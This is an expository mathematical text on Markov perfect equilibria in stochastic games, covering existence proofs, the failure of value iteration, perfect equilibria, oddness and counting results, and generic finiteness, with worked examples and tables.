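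Suppose the rule is to choose (A,A) whenever it is an equilibrium. The result is 2 when V is at most 4. If V is above 4, players would rather continue than finish, and the only equilibrium is (B,B), which is worth more than 3. A tiny increase in V can therefore raise the result from 2 to more than 3, so the contraction inequality fails. Always choosing (B,B) would avoid the jump in this game, but in some games no rule makes value iteration converge to a stationary equilibrium.

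Another idea is to keep all the equilibrium payoffs and apply Kakutani's theorem to the correspondence that maps each list of values to its set of equilibrium payoffs. He and Sun (2017), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, explain why this does not work directly. The sets are closed, and limits of equilibrium payoffs are again equilibrium payoffs, but the sets need not be convex. The coordination game with V = 0 has equilibria with payoffs (2, 2) and (1, 1), but none with payoffs (1.5, 1.5).

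The players could achieve (1.5, 1.5) if they both watched a coin toss and played A after heads and B after tails. Adding all such averages makes the sets convex and gives a fixed point. However, this fixed point is a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a public signal, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires them to randomise independently.

### A game that value iteration cannot solve

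Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, constructed a small game in which value iteration never finds the stationary equilibrium. There are two states, and only one player has a choice in each:

| State | Who chooses | Action | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
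| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The discount factor is 3/4. A player who always keeps gets 1 per period in their own state, for a total of 4.

The game has no stationary equilibrium in pure strategies, even though the players never move simultaneously and nothing is hidden from them. If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send, because reaching state 2 is worth 9 to player 1. If player 1 sends, player 2 also prefers to send, which gives 36/7 instead of 4. If player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep, because alternating between the states earns player 1 nothing. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep too, so in every case one of the players wants to switch.

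In the only stationary equilibrium, both players mix. Player 1 must therefore be indifferent in state 1 between keeping, which is worth 4, and sending, which is worth 3/4 of player 1's value in state 2. That value must then be 16/3. In state 2, player 1 gets 3 + (3/4)(16/3) = 7 when player 2 keeps and (3/4)(4) = 3 when player 2 sends. The average is 16/3 if player 2 sends with probability 5/12. The same calculation for player 2 gives a probability of 2/3 that player 1 sends.

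Value iteration does not find these probabilities. Let each player's gap be their value in the other player's state minus their value in their own. Sending is better than keeping exactly when 3/4 of the gap exceeds 1, so a player sends if the gap is above 4/3. Starting with all values at zero, the procedure runs as follows:

| Round | Player 1's gap | Player 2's gap | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
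| 1 | 0 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | send | keep |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | send | send |
| 4 | −2.25 | 1.5 | keep | send |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 6 | 1.25 | −1 | keep | keep |
| 7 | 2.94 | −1.75 | send | keep |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | send | send |

The gaps in one round determine the choices and the gaps in the next. Round 8 has the same gaps as round 3, so the procedure repeats rounds 3 to 7 forever. The choice of rule makes no difference, because neither player is ever indifferent.

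At the equilibrium, both gaps are exactly 4/3, and small changes in the values have large effects. If player 1's gap rises slightly above 4/3, player 1 switches from keeping to sending, and player 2's payoff in state 1 jumps from about 4 to about 6.

Knowing the correct payoff of every action would not be enough to find the equilibrium either. At the equilibrium, both of player 1's actions are worth 4 in state 1, so player 1 is willing to mix, but these values don't determine the proportions. If player 2 receives an extra 1/4 in every period that leads to state 1, player 1 sends with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3 in the new equilibrium, yet every action in every state is worth exactly as much to both players as before. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every two-state game has a counterpart with the same action values but a different equilibrium if the players take turns, each has at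 most two actions, transitions are deterministic and there is no pure stationary equilibrium. They suggest that an algorithm might avoid the problem by also using the values of the states. In this example, player 2's value in state 1 falls from 16/3 to 5, which would distinguish the two games.

The five repeating rounds describe a non-stationary equilibrium. The choices in each round are optimal if the values from the previous round describe what happens next. Playing the rounds in reverse order therefore gives a five-period cycle in which nobody gains by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium, and they proved that value iteration finds one in every game of this type if it breaks ties in favour of the higher total payoff.

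They also tested value iteration on random games in which players take turns, with two to five states and two to ten actions. It settled into a cycle of at most 100 rounds in 99.99 per cent of them. Nearly half of the games in which it failed to find a stationary equilibrium had no pure stationary equilibrium, and in the rest it missed one. In 26 per cent of the games where players moved simultaneously in ten states with three actions each, no tested version of value iteration reached a stationary equilibrium. Many algorithms in multi-agent reinforcement learning are built on value iteration, so these failures matter there too.

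### A fixed point in strategies and values

The existence proofs of the 1960s avoid having to choose among equilibria of the auxiliary games. They hold the opponents' strategies fixed and use the highest payoff each player could get, rather than an equilibrium payoff. This maximum is a single number, no matter how many equilibria the auxiliary game has.

Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, looked for values and strategies at the same time. In a finite discounted game, the argument starts with any pair (V, σ), where V gives each player a value in each state and σ is a profile of stationary strategies. If no current payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the values can be confined to the range from −M/(1 − δ) to M/(1 − δ). The correspondence assigns to (V, σ) all pairs (W, τ) that satisfy two conditions for every player i and state s:

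- Wᵢ(s) is the highest payoff that player i can get in the auxiliary game built from V, when the others play σ.
- τᵢ(s) is a strategy that achieves this payoff.

This correspondence satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. Best replies exist, form convex sets and have a closed graph for the same reasons as in Nash's 1950 proof, since the auxiliary payoffs are continuous in both V and σ. The new values W are unique, so the set of pairs is also convex. These values stay in the permitted range because M + δM/(1 − δ) = M/(1 − δ).

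At a fixed point, V = W and σ = τ. Each player's strategy then earns exactly V in the auxiliary games, so V satisfies the value equation for σ. No action earns more than V, so no player can gain by deviating for one period. By the one-shot deviation principle, σ is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

The stationary equilibrium of the previous game is such a fixed point. Player 1's values are 4 in state 1 and 16/3 in state 2, and player 2's are 16/3 and 4. Given these values, the player choosing is indifferent between the two actions and can therefore mix with the equilibrium probabilities, 2/3 and 5/12, which reproduce the values. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, even though value iteration moves away from this one.

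Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, used the same idea but needed a fixed point only in the strategies. If the opponents' stationary strategies are fixed, a player faces a one-person decision problem, and the contraction argument gives a unique list of optimal values. Write β(σ) for these values and F_σ for the operator that has them as its fixed point. If the profile changes from σ to σ′, the contraction inequality gives

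‖β(σ′) − β(σ)‖ ≤ ‖F_σ′ β(σ) − F_σ β(σ)‖ / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side goes to zero as σ′ approaches σ, so β is continuous. Fink's correspondence assigns to σ all profiles in which players use only actions that are optimal given β(σ). These are exactly the stationary strategies that are best replies to σ from every state.

This solves the problem that payoffs are not linear in a player's own stationary strategy. Once the continuation values are fixed, the payoff in each state is linear in the player's probabilities there, so the best replies form a convex set. In the coordination game that ends after (A,A), suppose the opponent plays A with the equilibrium probability √2 − 1. A player who chooses A with probability p in every period then earns 4 − 2√2 for every p from 0 to 1. The set of best replies is therefore the whole interval, even though the payoff is not linear in p against most other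 strategies of the opponent.

Sorin gives a third version, which builds the auxiliary games from the players' actual values under σ instead of their optimal ones. The two lists of values can differ when σ is not an equilibrium, but they agree at a fixed point.

Every finite discounted stochastic game therefore has a Markov perfect equilibrium, whether or not value iteration converges. Herings and Peeters credit the result to Fink, Takahashi and Matthew Sobel, whose paper appeared in 1971. Fink's proof allows players to have different discount factors and covers countably many states if payoffs are bounded. Takahashi's theorem allows infinitely many actions if the action sets are compact and the payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous. Instead of discounting, it assumes that play stops in each period with at least some fixed positive probability. When the state space is uncountable,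 a Markov perfect equilibrium can fail to exist.

Herings and Peeters write the conditions for equilibrium as a single system in strategies and values. For each action, let λ be the amount by which its auxiliary payoff falls short of the player's value in that state. The system requires that

auxiliary payoff + λ = value, λ ≥ 0, probability ≥ 0, and λ × probability = 0,

and that each player's probabilities add up to 1 in each state. The condition on the product means that players use only actions without a shortfall. Any solution gives an equilibrium, and the system can have many solutions. Like Nash's proofs for one-shot games, the fixed-point arguments show only that there is at least one.

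### A continuous map

Deng and colleagues proved existence with Brouwer's theorem instead, by extending the map T from Nash's 1951 proof. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be player i's total payoff from choosing action a once in state s and then returning to the strategy σᵢ, while everyone else follows σ. The gain from the action is

gᵢ(s, a) = max(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)),

where Vᵢ(s) is the value under σ. As in Nash's map, the new probability of an action is its old probability plus its gain, divided by 1 plus the sum of that player's gains in the state.

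If both players mix evenly in the coordination game that ends after (A,A), their value is 1.2. Choosing A once is worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and choosing B once is worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The gain from A is 0.1, so the map raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545.

Because Q measures a deviation in one period only, the value 1.2 is the average of 1.3 and 1.1. The actions that a player uses therefore cannot all do better than the current strategy, and Nash's argument relies on this to show that every fixed point is an equilibrium. As the earlier discussion of this game showed, the payoffs from switching permanently to A or B do not average to 1.2. Deng and colleagues used permanent switches in a 2021 version of the proof, which also works because switching permanently to an action in one state is profitable exactly when choosing it once is.

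All gains are therefore zero at a fixed point, so the profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium by the one-shot deviation principle. Conversely, all gains are zero at an equilibrium, so the map leaves the profile unchanged.

Brouwer's theorem also requires the map to be continuous. Deng and colleagues proved that if no probability in σ changes by more than d, no probability in its image changes by more than

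11nS²A²r · d/(1 − δ)²,

where n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions and r an upper bound on the payoffs, which they assume to be non-negative. The factor multiplying d is large even in small games. For the game of Zinkevich and colleagues it is 16,896. It also grows rapidly as δ approaches 1, because a small change in behaviour can then affect payoffs over many periods.

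Such a bound makes it possible to work with approximate solutions. If the map changes no probability by more than a small ε, no player can gain more than a game-dependent constant times √ε by deviating. Deng and colleagues needed this to determine the problem's computational complexity, and they note that proofs using Kakutani's theorem generally do not provide it.

Applying the map repeatedly still does not reliably find an equilibrium. If the players repeat matching pennies forever, their current actions do not affect the value of future play, so the map is identical to Nash's and its iterates move away from the equilibrium in the same way.

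### Trembling hands in every state

Fink remarked that the existence proof still works if players may use only a closed convex subset of their strategies. This is enough to extend Selten's theorem on trembling-hand perfection to discounted stochastic games. Thuijsman, Tijs and Vrieze (1991), in *Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, require players to choose every action in every state with at least a small positive probability. The strategies that meet this requirement form a closed convex set, so each of these perturbed games has a stationary equilibrium. Selten's limit argument then works as it does for one-shot games, because discounted payoffs are continuous in stationary strategies. The argument can fail for long-run average payoffs, which need not be continuous.

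Thuijsman and colleagues also show how to recognise a perfect equilibrium from the auxiliary games. The equilibrium must be the limit of a sequence of profiles that give every action positive probability, and every action it uses must be a best reply in the auxiliary games built from those profiles. The values in these games account for future mistakes by all players, including the one choosing the reply. It is enough to consider mistakes with the same minimum probability for all actions in all states.

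Mistakes can matter even where current payoffs are all equal. Suppose two players each choose A or B in state 1 and receive 0 that period. If both choose A, they move to state 2, where each receives 1 in every period thereafter. Otherwise they stay in state 1. With δ = 1/2, state 2 is worth 2, which is discounted to 1 in the period before. If both players always choose B, the value of state 1 is 0, and the auxiliary game pays both players 1 at (A,A) and 0 elsewhere. This is the same game as the one-shot example at the beginning, which has two equilibria.

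As in that game, always choosing B is an equilibrium but not a trembling-hand perfect one, and the only perfect equilibrium is for both players to choose A.

Perfection does not always select the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. Li, Dang and Herings (2024), in *Computing perfect stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, give an example with two states, each of which is equally likely to come next whatever the players do. In the second state there is nothing to decide and nothing to earn. In the first, the players face this game:

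| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The game has three stationary equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or both choose C. Only the equilibrium with B is perfect, because B weakly dominates A and C. The equilibrium with C gives each player twice the payoff of the one with B.

Li and colleagues point out that checking whether a stationary equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for this check is unlikely to exist. Instead of computing any stationary equilibrium and then checking it, their algorithm follows a path of equilibria as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. The path ends at a perfect equilibrium.

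## Counting by backward induction in games that end

A game with a last period avoids the circularity that can make value iteration fail. In that period, the players face an ordinary one-shot game in each state, because no further play follows. The equilibria of these games determine the value of each state, and those values serve as the continuation payoffs in the auxiliary games of the period before. The same step is then repeated for each earlier period, back to the first.

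Backward induction finds every equilibrium and shows that their number is typically odd. Behaviour can change as the end approaches, so strategies depend on the date as well as the state. We can treat the date as part of the state, so the definition of a Markov perfect equilibrium stays the same.

### A sum of odd numbers

Suppose every state has its own payoffs in every period. The oddness theorem for one-shot games implies that, for almost all payoffs, each state has an odd number of equilibria in the last period. A plan for the last period selects one equilibrium in each state. The number of plans is a product of odd numbers, so it is odd.

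Each plan fixes the values of the last period and therefore the auxiliary games of the period before. If each of those games also has an odd number of equilibria, the number of ways to extend the plan back by one period is again a product of odd numbers. The total for the last two periods is

Σ over plans c of [Π over states s of n(s, c)],

where n(s, c) is the number of equilibria of the auxiliary game in state s under plan c. This is a sum of an odd number of odd numbers, so it is odd. For example, if there is one state and its last-period game has three equilibria, these might leave one, three and one equilibria in the period before, which makes five in total. The same step works for every earlier period.

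We still have to show that, for almost all payoffs, the one-shot theorem applies to the auxiliary games. Under a given plan, the payoffs in an auxiliary game are the current payoffs plus a fixed list of numbers, the discounted values of what comes next. The exceptional one-shot games have measure zero, and shifting a set does not change its measure. So for each plan, the current payoffs that produce an exceptional auxiliary game have measure zero. Since there are finitely many plans, the current payoffs that produce one under at least one plan also have measure zero. By Fubini's theorem, so do the exceptions among complete lists of payoffs for all periods.

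This argument works for any transition probabilities and any discount factor, including 1. But each period's payoffs must be able to vary while later periods' payoffs stay fixed.

### Repeating the same game

Repeating the same game every period violates this condition, because changing the payoffs in one period also changes them in the others. These repeated games have measure zero among games whose payoffs can differ from period to period, so we have to count the equilibria of repeated games separately.

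Two players play the coordination game twice and observe the first result before choosing again. The one-shot game has three equilibria, (A,A), (B,B) and a mixed one, which give each player payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

If strategies ignore the first period's result, the second period adds the same amount to every first-period payoff. The first-period game then has its usual three equilibria whichever equilibrium is played in the second, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 equilibria. With T periods there are 3ᵀ.

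If strategies can react to the first result, the players can choose a different second-period equilibrium after each of the four possible action profiles. That allows 3⁴ = 81 continuation plans, and each changes the first-period game in its own way. The number of subgame-perfect equilibria then depends on the discount factor δ:

- With δ = 1/2, there are 243. Second-period values differ by at most 4/3, which is worth 2/3 in the first period. A player who leaves (A,A) or (B,B) loses at least 1 immediately, so both remain strict equilibria under every plan. There is also one mixed equilibrium, so each plan has three.
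- With δ = 0.9, there are 213. The largest difference is now worth 1.2, which is enough to draw a player away from (B,B). This happens under the 15 plans in which the mixed equilibrium follows (B,B) and (A,A) follows at least one of the two mismatches. Only (A,A) survives in the first period under those plans, and the other 66 plans still have three equilibria each.
- With δ = 1, there are infinitely many.

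In the last case, suppose the players repeat their actions after (A,A) or (B,B), and play (A,A) after a mismatch. Each player's total is 4 if the first result is (A,A) and 2 otherwise. Apart from a change of scale, this is the earlier one-shot game with exactly two equilibria. If instead one mismatch leads to (A,A) and the other to (B,B), the player who can deviate from (B,B) to the mismatch that leads to (A,A) is indifferent about doing so, and there is an interval of equilibria. So repeating a game with only regular equilibria can produce exact ties. Slightly raising the first-period payoffs at (B,B), without changing the second period, removes these ties.

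In 1985, Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna used the same freedom to choose among later equilibria. They showed that in some finitely repeated games, players can sustain a wide range of payoffs by rewarding or punishing earlier behaviour.

### Which parts of the past count as the state

The repeated coordination game with δ = 1/2 has 9 or 243 equilibria, depending on how much of the past the state includes. Maskin and Tirole derive the state from the payoffs instead of assuming it. Roughly, two histories of equal length belong to the same state if they leave each player with the same preferences over future behaviour. In this game, past payoffs do not affect preferences over later play, so all four first-round outcomes belong to one state and the count is 9.

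If payoffs could vary freely, second-period payoffs would depend at least slightly on the first result. Each result would then be a separate state, and all 243 equilibria would be Markov perfect. Maskin and Tirole therefore fix the grouping of histories into states and consider only payoffs consistent with it. They prove that almost every finite-horizon game in such a class has finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and that each of these is robust, meaning that any game with slightly different payoffs has a Markov perfect equilibrium nearby, even if the new payoffs make more of the past relevant.

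The proof is by induction on the number of periods. Each step adds a small bonus to the payoffs from each combination of first-period actions, which can remove ties in the first period without changing later incentives. The argument for oddness uses the same freedom to adjust payoffs. Here "almost every" means an open and dense set of games. The theorem concerns finiteness and robustness, not parity.

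Maskin and Tirole describe an exceptional game in which robustness fails. Player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 observes the choice and then chooses L or R. In each game of a sequence, player 2 strictly prefers L after U and R after D, so player 1 chooses U. These preferences weaken along the sequence, and in the limit player 2 is indifferent between L and R. Player 1's choice then no longer affects player 2's preferences, so a Markov strategy for player 2 must ignore that choice, and player 1 switches to D.

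### States that only move forward

Some games have no last period but still move in only one direction. In chess, the number of pieces never increases, and in a patent race, firms do not forget what they have learned. *Recursive Lexicographical Search* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2016) calls these directional dynamic games and extends backward induction from dates to states. Its method, state recursion, first solves the states that play cannot leave, then the states that lead only to those, and so on.

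If the state must change every period until play reaches a final state, each step before that is a one-shot game and the earlier argument for oddness applies. If play can stay in the same state for more than one period, the value of that state depends on what the players do there, as in the coordination game that ends after (A,A). For such games, we need to know that each step has an odd number of equilibria before we can add these numbers to show that the total is odd.

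Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning proved this for a model of two firms that sell an identical product. The firm with the lower cost serves the whole market at a price equal to its rival's cost. In each period, either firm can pay to adopt the best available technology, which it starts using in the next period. The state consists of the two firms' costs and the cost of the best technology, none of which rises over time.

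Suppose both firms have a cost of 1, the best technology has a cost of 0 and cannot improve, adopting it costs 0.4, and δ = 1/2. A firm that invests alone will earn 1 in every later period, which is worth 1 today, so it gains 0.6. If both invest, competition eliminates their profits and each loses 0.4. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one firm invests and the other does not. In the third, each firm invests with probability 0.6 in every period until at least one has done so, and investing is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 = 0, the same as waiting.

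When the technology can still improve, each firm can be indifferent between investing and not investing at up to two probabilities that its rival invests. If both firms have two such probabilities, the state has five equilibria, one pure and four mixed. The 2015 draft of *Recursive Lexicographical Search* proves that a state always has 1, 3 or 5 equilibria when the firms decide simultaneously, and 1 or 3 when they take turns. The whole game must therefore have an odd number of equilibria.

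To list all the equilibria, the algorithm gives each state a digit that records which of its equilibria is selected, then counts upwards like a car's odometer. The number of values a digit can take depends on the digits of later states, so the algorithm recalculates these limits as it goes and skips combinations that do not exist. Its running time is proportional to the number of equilibria it finds. If only some of the equilibria in each state can be found, the algorithm still works, but the list may be incomplete.

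With three possible cost levels there are 14 states. Four of them are states in which the best technology has reached its lowest cost and neither firm has adopted it. If each of these four has three equilibria, there are 81 ways to choose among them, as in the repeated coordination game. Only one other state can have more than one equilibrium, so the total lies between 81 and 405. The total in the draft's own example is 127:

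| Cost levels | How firms decide | Markov perfect equilibria | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Simultaneously | 127 | 0.008 seconds |
| 4 | Simultaneously | 46,707 | 0.334 seconds |
| 5 | Simultaneously | 192,736,405 | 45 minutes |
| 5 | In turn | 1 | 0.006 seconds |

All four totals are odd. The equilibrium in the last row is unique because the technology improves in every period until it reaches its lowest cost. Until then, the state never repeats and only one firm at a time has a decision to make, so that firm compares two known values.

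Many of these equilibria differ only in what firms would do in states that play never reaches. *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (2015), a companion paper, reports that the 192,736,405 equilibria produce only 63,676 different pairs of profits. When technological progress is random, there are fewer equilibria (164,295,079) but more pairs of profits (1,679,461).

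A few of the published totals are even, which is impossible if every state has 1, 3 or 5 equilibria. For one game in which firms take turns, the companion paper gives 17,826 equilibria in a chart of profits and half as many, 8,913, in a chart of efficiency. Profits depend on which firm can invest first, so the first chart may show each equilibrium twice. Double counting could also explain a total of 3,138,026 in the 2015 draft, which is twice an odd number. It does not explain the totals for a game with simultaneous decisions, where the two charts give 28,528,484 and 14,264,242, because the smaller number is also even. That count either contains an error or comes from a game with exact ties.

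### When states can recur

State recursion can handle some loops. If play can move back and forth between two states, we can merge them and solve them together before turning to earlier states. But if play can reach any state from any other, merging them all gives back the original game, and there is no final state to start from.

We could instead stop an infinite game after T periods, count the equilibria and let T grow. Maskin and Tirole note that limits of the shortened games' equilibria are equilibria of the infinite game. But these limits can depend on the date, and the counts need not approach the number of stationary equilibria. For example, the coordination game has 3ᵀ equilibria when players repeat it T times and ignore past results, but only three stationary equilibria when they repeat it forever.

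Even when the shortened games have as many equilibria as the infinite game has stationary equilibria, the equilibria can differ. In the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues, value iteration never produces a tie, so each shortened game has exactly one equilibrium. The infinite game also has exactly one stationary equilibrium, but the equilibria of the shortened games approach the five-period cycle rather than that stationary equilibrium.

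Haller and Lagunoff observe that a finite horizon amounts to setting the discount factor to zero after some date. They assume a positive discount factor in every period, so they could not use Maskin and Tirole's induction and had to study the equilibrium conditions of all states at once.

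## Proofs that almost every stochastic game has finitely many equilibria

When the players, actions, states, transition probabilities and discount factors are fixed, a stochastic game has finitely many Markov perfect equilibria for all payoffs outside a set of measure zero. Haller and Lagunoff proved this in 2000, and their result holds even if play can return to earlier states.

If a stochastic game has only one state, its Markov perfect equilibria are repetitions of one-shot equilibria, so Harsanyi's theorem implies that almost every such game has finitely many. With more states, Harsanyi's theorem does not apply directly, and turning the stochastic game into a one-shot game does not help.

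### Payoffs that are not linear

Suppose all players follow stationary strategies. Let u be the list of a player's expected current payoffs in each state, and let T be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another. Solving the value equation gives

V = (I − δT)⁻¹u,

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of u and T are polynomials in the players' probabilities, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials. In the coordination game that ends after (A,A), the denominator is 1 + pq.

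In that game's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability √2 − 1, which is irrational although all the payoffs and the discount factor are rational. By contrast, the probabilities at an isolated equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game with rational payoffs are always rational, because they are the only solution to the indifference conditions, which are linear equations with rational coefficients.

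A stochastic game can also have more equilibria than a one-shot game with the same number of actions. Suppose two players face the following payoffs in every period until both choose A, which ends the game. The discount factor is 1/2.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 3/2 |
| **B** | 3/2, 0 | x, x |

If the opponent chooses A with probability q, a player who mixes must get the same value V from both actions:

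A: 2q + (1 − q)V/2 = V

B: 3q/2 + (1 − q)x + V/2 = V.

Eliminating V gives x = ψ(q), where

ψ(q) = q(1 − 3q) / [2(1 − q²)].

When x = 1/24, the two solutions are q = 1/7 and q = 1/5. Whether a player is indifferent depends only on the other player's probability, so each player can use either value, which gives four mixed equilibria. In a fifth equilibrium, both players always choose B. There are no others, because B is the only best reply to an opponent who always chooses the same action. A typical one-shot game with two players and two actions each has at most three equilibria.

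### Payoffs that are tied together

Treating each pure stationary strategy as a single action in a large one-shot game, to avoid the nonlinearity, can change the equilibria. In the coordination game that ends after (A,A), the actions would be "always A" and "always B", with a payoff of 2 to each player if they match and 0 if they don't. The mixed equilibrium of this one-shot game has probabilities of 1/2 instead of √2 − 1, because each player randomises once, at the start, instead of in every period.

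Even where the equilibria do correspond, a theorem about almost every one-shot game may not cover any of the large games that come from stochastic games. A stochastic game with two players, two states and two actions per player in each state has 16 payoffs. Each player has four pure stationary strategies, so the large game has 32 payoffs. The large games produced this way therefore form a set of measure zero among one-shot games of that size.

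Game trees have the same problem. As Huttegger points out in *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form*, the tree of the earlier market-entry game has three ends and therefore six payoffs, while the corresponding table has eight. Small changes in the six payoffs shift how likely the monopolist must be to fight to deter the entrant, but there is still a continuum of equilibria in which the entrant stays out. The change that removed this continuum earlier, a small bonus for planning to yield when the entrant stays out, is possible in the table but not in the tree.

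For game trees, it is therefore more useful to count outcomes, which are probability distributions over the ends of the tree. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, studied equilibria in which every decision is optimal for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs about what has happened. They extended the finiteness theorem to trees by showing that, for almost all payoffs at the ends of a tree, each connected set of equilibria leads to a single outcome, so there are finitely many outcomes even when there are infinitely many equilibria.

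Markov perfection rules out the continuum in the entry game, because the monopolist's decision is a separate state in which it must yield. But payoff ties can also create infinitely many equilibria when every decision matters. In *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms*, Govindan and McLennan (2001) found games with three or more players that have infinitely many equilibrium outcome distributions for an open set of payoffs. In these games, several combinations of actions lead to the same outcome and so must have the same payoffs.

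Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter (2014), in *Determinacy of Equilibrium in Outcome Game Forms*, give a smaller example, with outcomes a, b and c. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses U or D:

| | L, U | R, U | L, D | R, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | a | a | c | c |
| **E** | b | b | a | a |
| **S** | a | c | a | c |
| **W** | b | a | b | a |

For instance, let players 1 and 3 receive 1 from a and 0 from the other outcomes, and let player 2 receive 2 from a, 1 from b and 0 from c. If players 2 and 3 mix evenly, all four rows give outcome a with probability 1/2, so player 1 is indifferent. Player 3's choice matters only in rows N and E, and player 3 is indifferent if these are equally likely. Player 2's choice matters only in rows S and W, and player 2 is indifferent if W is twice as likely as S.

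Player 1 can therefore divide the probability in any way between the pair N, E and the pair S, W. The probability of outcome b ranges from 1/4 to 1/3, and player 2's payoff from 5/4 to 4/3. Small changes in the nine payoffs change the proportions within each pair, but player 1 can still divide the probability freely between the pairs. Ties among payoffs can thus make finiteness false, so stochastic games need their own proof.

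### Haller and Lagunoff's proof

The proof starts with equilibria in which every player uses every action in every state. It fixes one reference action for each player and state. At such an equilibrium, moving a little probability from the reference action to another action on every visit to the state must have zero first-order effect on the player's value. This gives one equation for each player, state and non-reference action, so there are as many equations as free probabilities.

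The main step is to show that the derivative of these equations with respect to the payoffs has full rank, which means that changing the payoffs while holding the strategies fixed can move the left-hand sides in any direction. Haller and Lagunoff call their proof of this "lengthy and tedious", because a payoff in one state affects the values of all the states from which play can reach it. Two facts make the calculation manageable. Each player's equations contain only that player's payoffs, so the derivative splits into one block per player. Each block has full row rank because it is the product of a matrix with full row rank and an invertible matrix.

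By the implicit function theorem, we can then choose as many payoffs as there are equations and, near any solution, write them as a smooth function of the strategies and the remaining payoffs. In the game with five equilibria, we can choose the two payoffs at (B,B). If the players choose A with probabilities p and q, player 1's payoff at (B,B) must be ψ(q) and player 2's must be ψ(p).

As q increases from 0, ψ(q) rises to a peak of about 0.0429 at q ≈ 0.172, then falls to 0 at q = 1/3. If x is positive but below the peak, each player has two possible probabilities. If x is above the peak, there are none, and always choosing B is the only equilibrium. If x equals the peak, the four mixed equilibria merge into one, which leaves two equilibria.

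The derivative of ψ is zero at the peak, so the peak is a critical value. By Sard's theorem, the set of critical values has measure zero. Here it consists of two lines in the plane of the players' payoffs at (B,B), one line for each player, on which that player's payoff equals the peak. Away from the critical values, each solution is isolated by the inverse function theorem.

Harsanyi uses one formula to recover the whole game from any equilibrium with a given set of used actions. Haller and Lagunoff have only local formulas, because which payoffs they solve for may depend on the strategies. So they apply Sard's theorem to one small region at a time. Countably many regions cover all the solutions, and a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero.

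The last step is to show that the isolated equilibria are finite in number. A limit of equilibria that use every action still satisfies the equations, even if some of its probabilities are zero, so it is also isolated for almost all payoffs. The set of equilibria and their limits is compact and consists of isolated points, and is therefore finite.

In other equilibria, players leave some actions unused. Deleting these actions gives a smaller stochastic game in which the same strategies use every available action. By the argument above, almost every smaller game has finitely many such equilibria. The payoffs from the deleted actions can take any value, so by Fubini's theorem the exceptions also have measure zero among the original games. Since there are finitely many ways to choose which actions to delete, almost every stochastic game has finitely many equilibria.

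The theorem holds for any transition probabilities and any discount factors between 0 and 1, which may differ between players. The exceptional payoffs can depend on these probabilities and discount factors. Without the restriction to stationary strategies, greater patience can greatly enlarge the set of equilibria. Haller and Lagunoff cite Prajit Dutta's 1995 theorem that, under certain conditions, sufficiently patient players can achieve almost any payoffs above a minimum that each can secure.

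Haller and Lagunoff also considered using semi-algebraic geometry, which studies sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. They expected it to shorten the later steps, but not the full-rank calculation.

### Regularity from single-period deviations

Haller and Lagunoff's conditions do not restrict unused actions, so an equilibrium can satisfy them and still disappear when payoffs change slightly. For example, suppose two players repeat a game in which each gets 1 at (A,A) and 0 otherwise. Always choosing B is an equilibrium, and it satisfies the conditions trivially because deleting the unused action A leaves each player with only one action. But this equilibrium disappears when the payoffs at (B,B) fall slightly below 0.

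Doraszelski and Escobar (2010), in *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games*, closed this gap by considering deviations that last for one period. As before, let Q(s, a) be a player's total payoff from choosing action a once in state s and then returning to the original strategy. With a* as the reference action and σ(s, a) as the probability of a, an equilibrium must satisfy

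σ(s, a) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)] = 0

for every other action a, and the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Doraszelski and Escobar call an equilibrium regular if the derivative of this whole system with respect to the probabilities is invertible. For an unused action, the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) is a factor of the determinant. In a regular equilibrium, unused actions are therefore strictly worse than the ones in use.

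In the coordination game that ends after (A,A), choosing A once instead of B gives the row player an advantage of

(q² + 2q − 1)/(1 + pq).

The column player's advantage has the same formula with p and q exchanged. At the mixed equilibrium, the Jacobian matrix of the two advantages with respect to p and q has determinant −(1 + √2)², or about −5.83, so the equilibrium is regular. In the game with five equilibria, the corresponding determinant is zero when x is at the peak.

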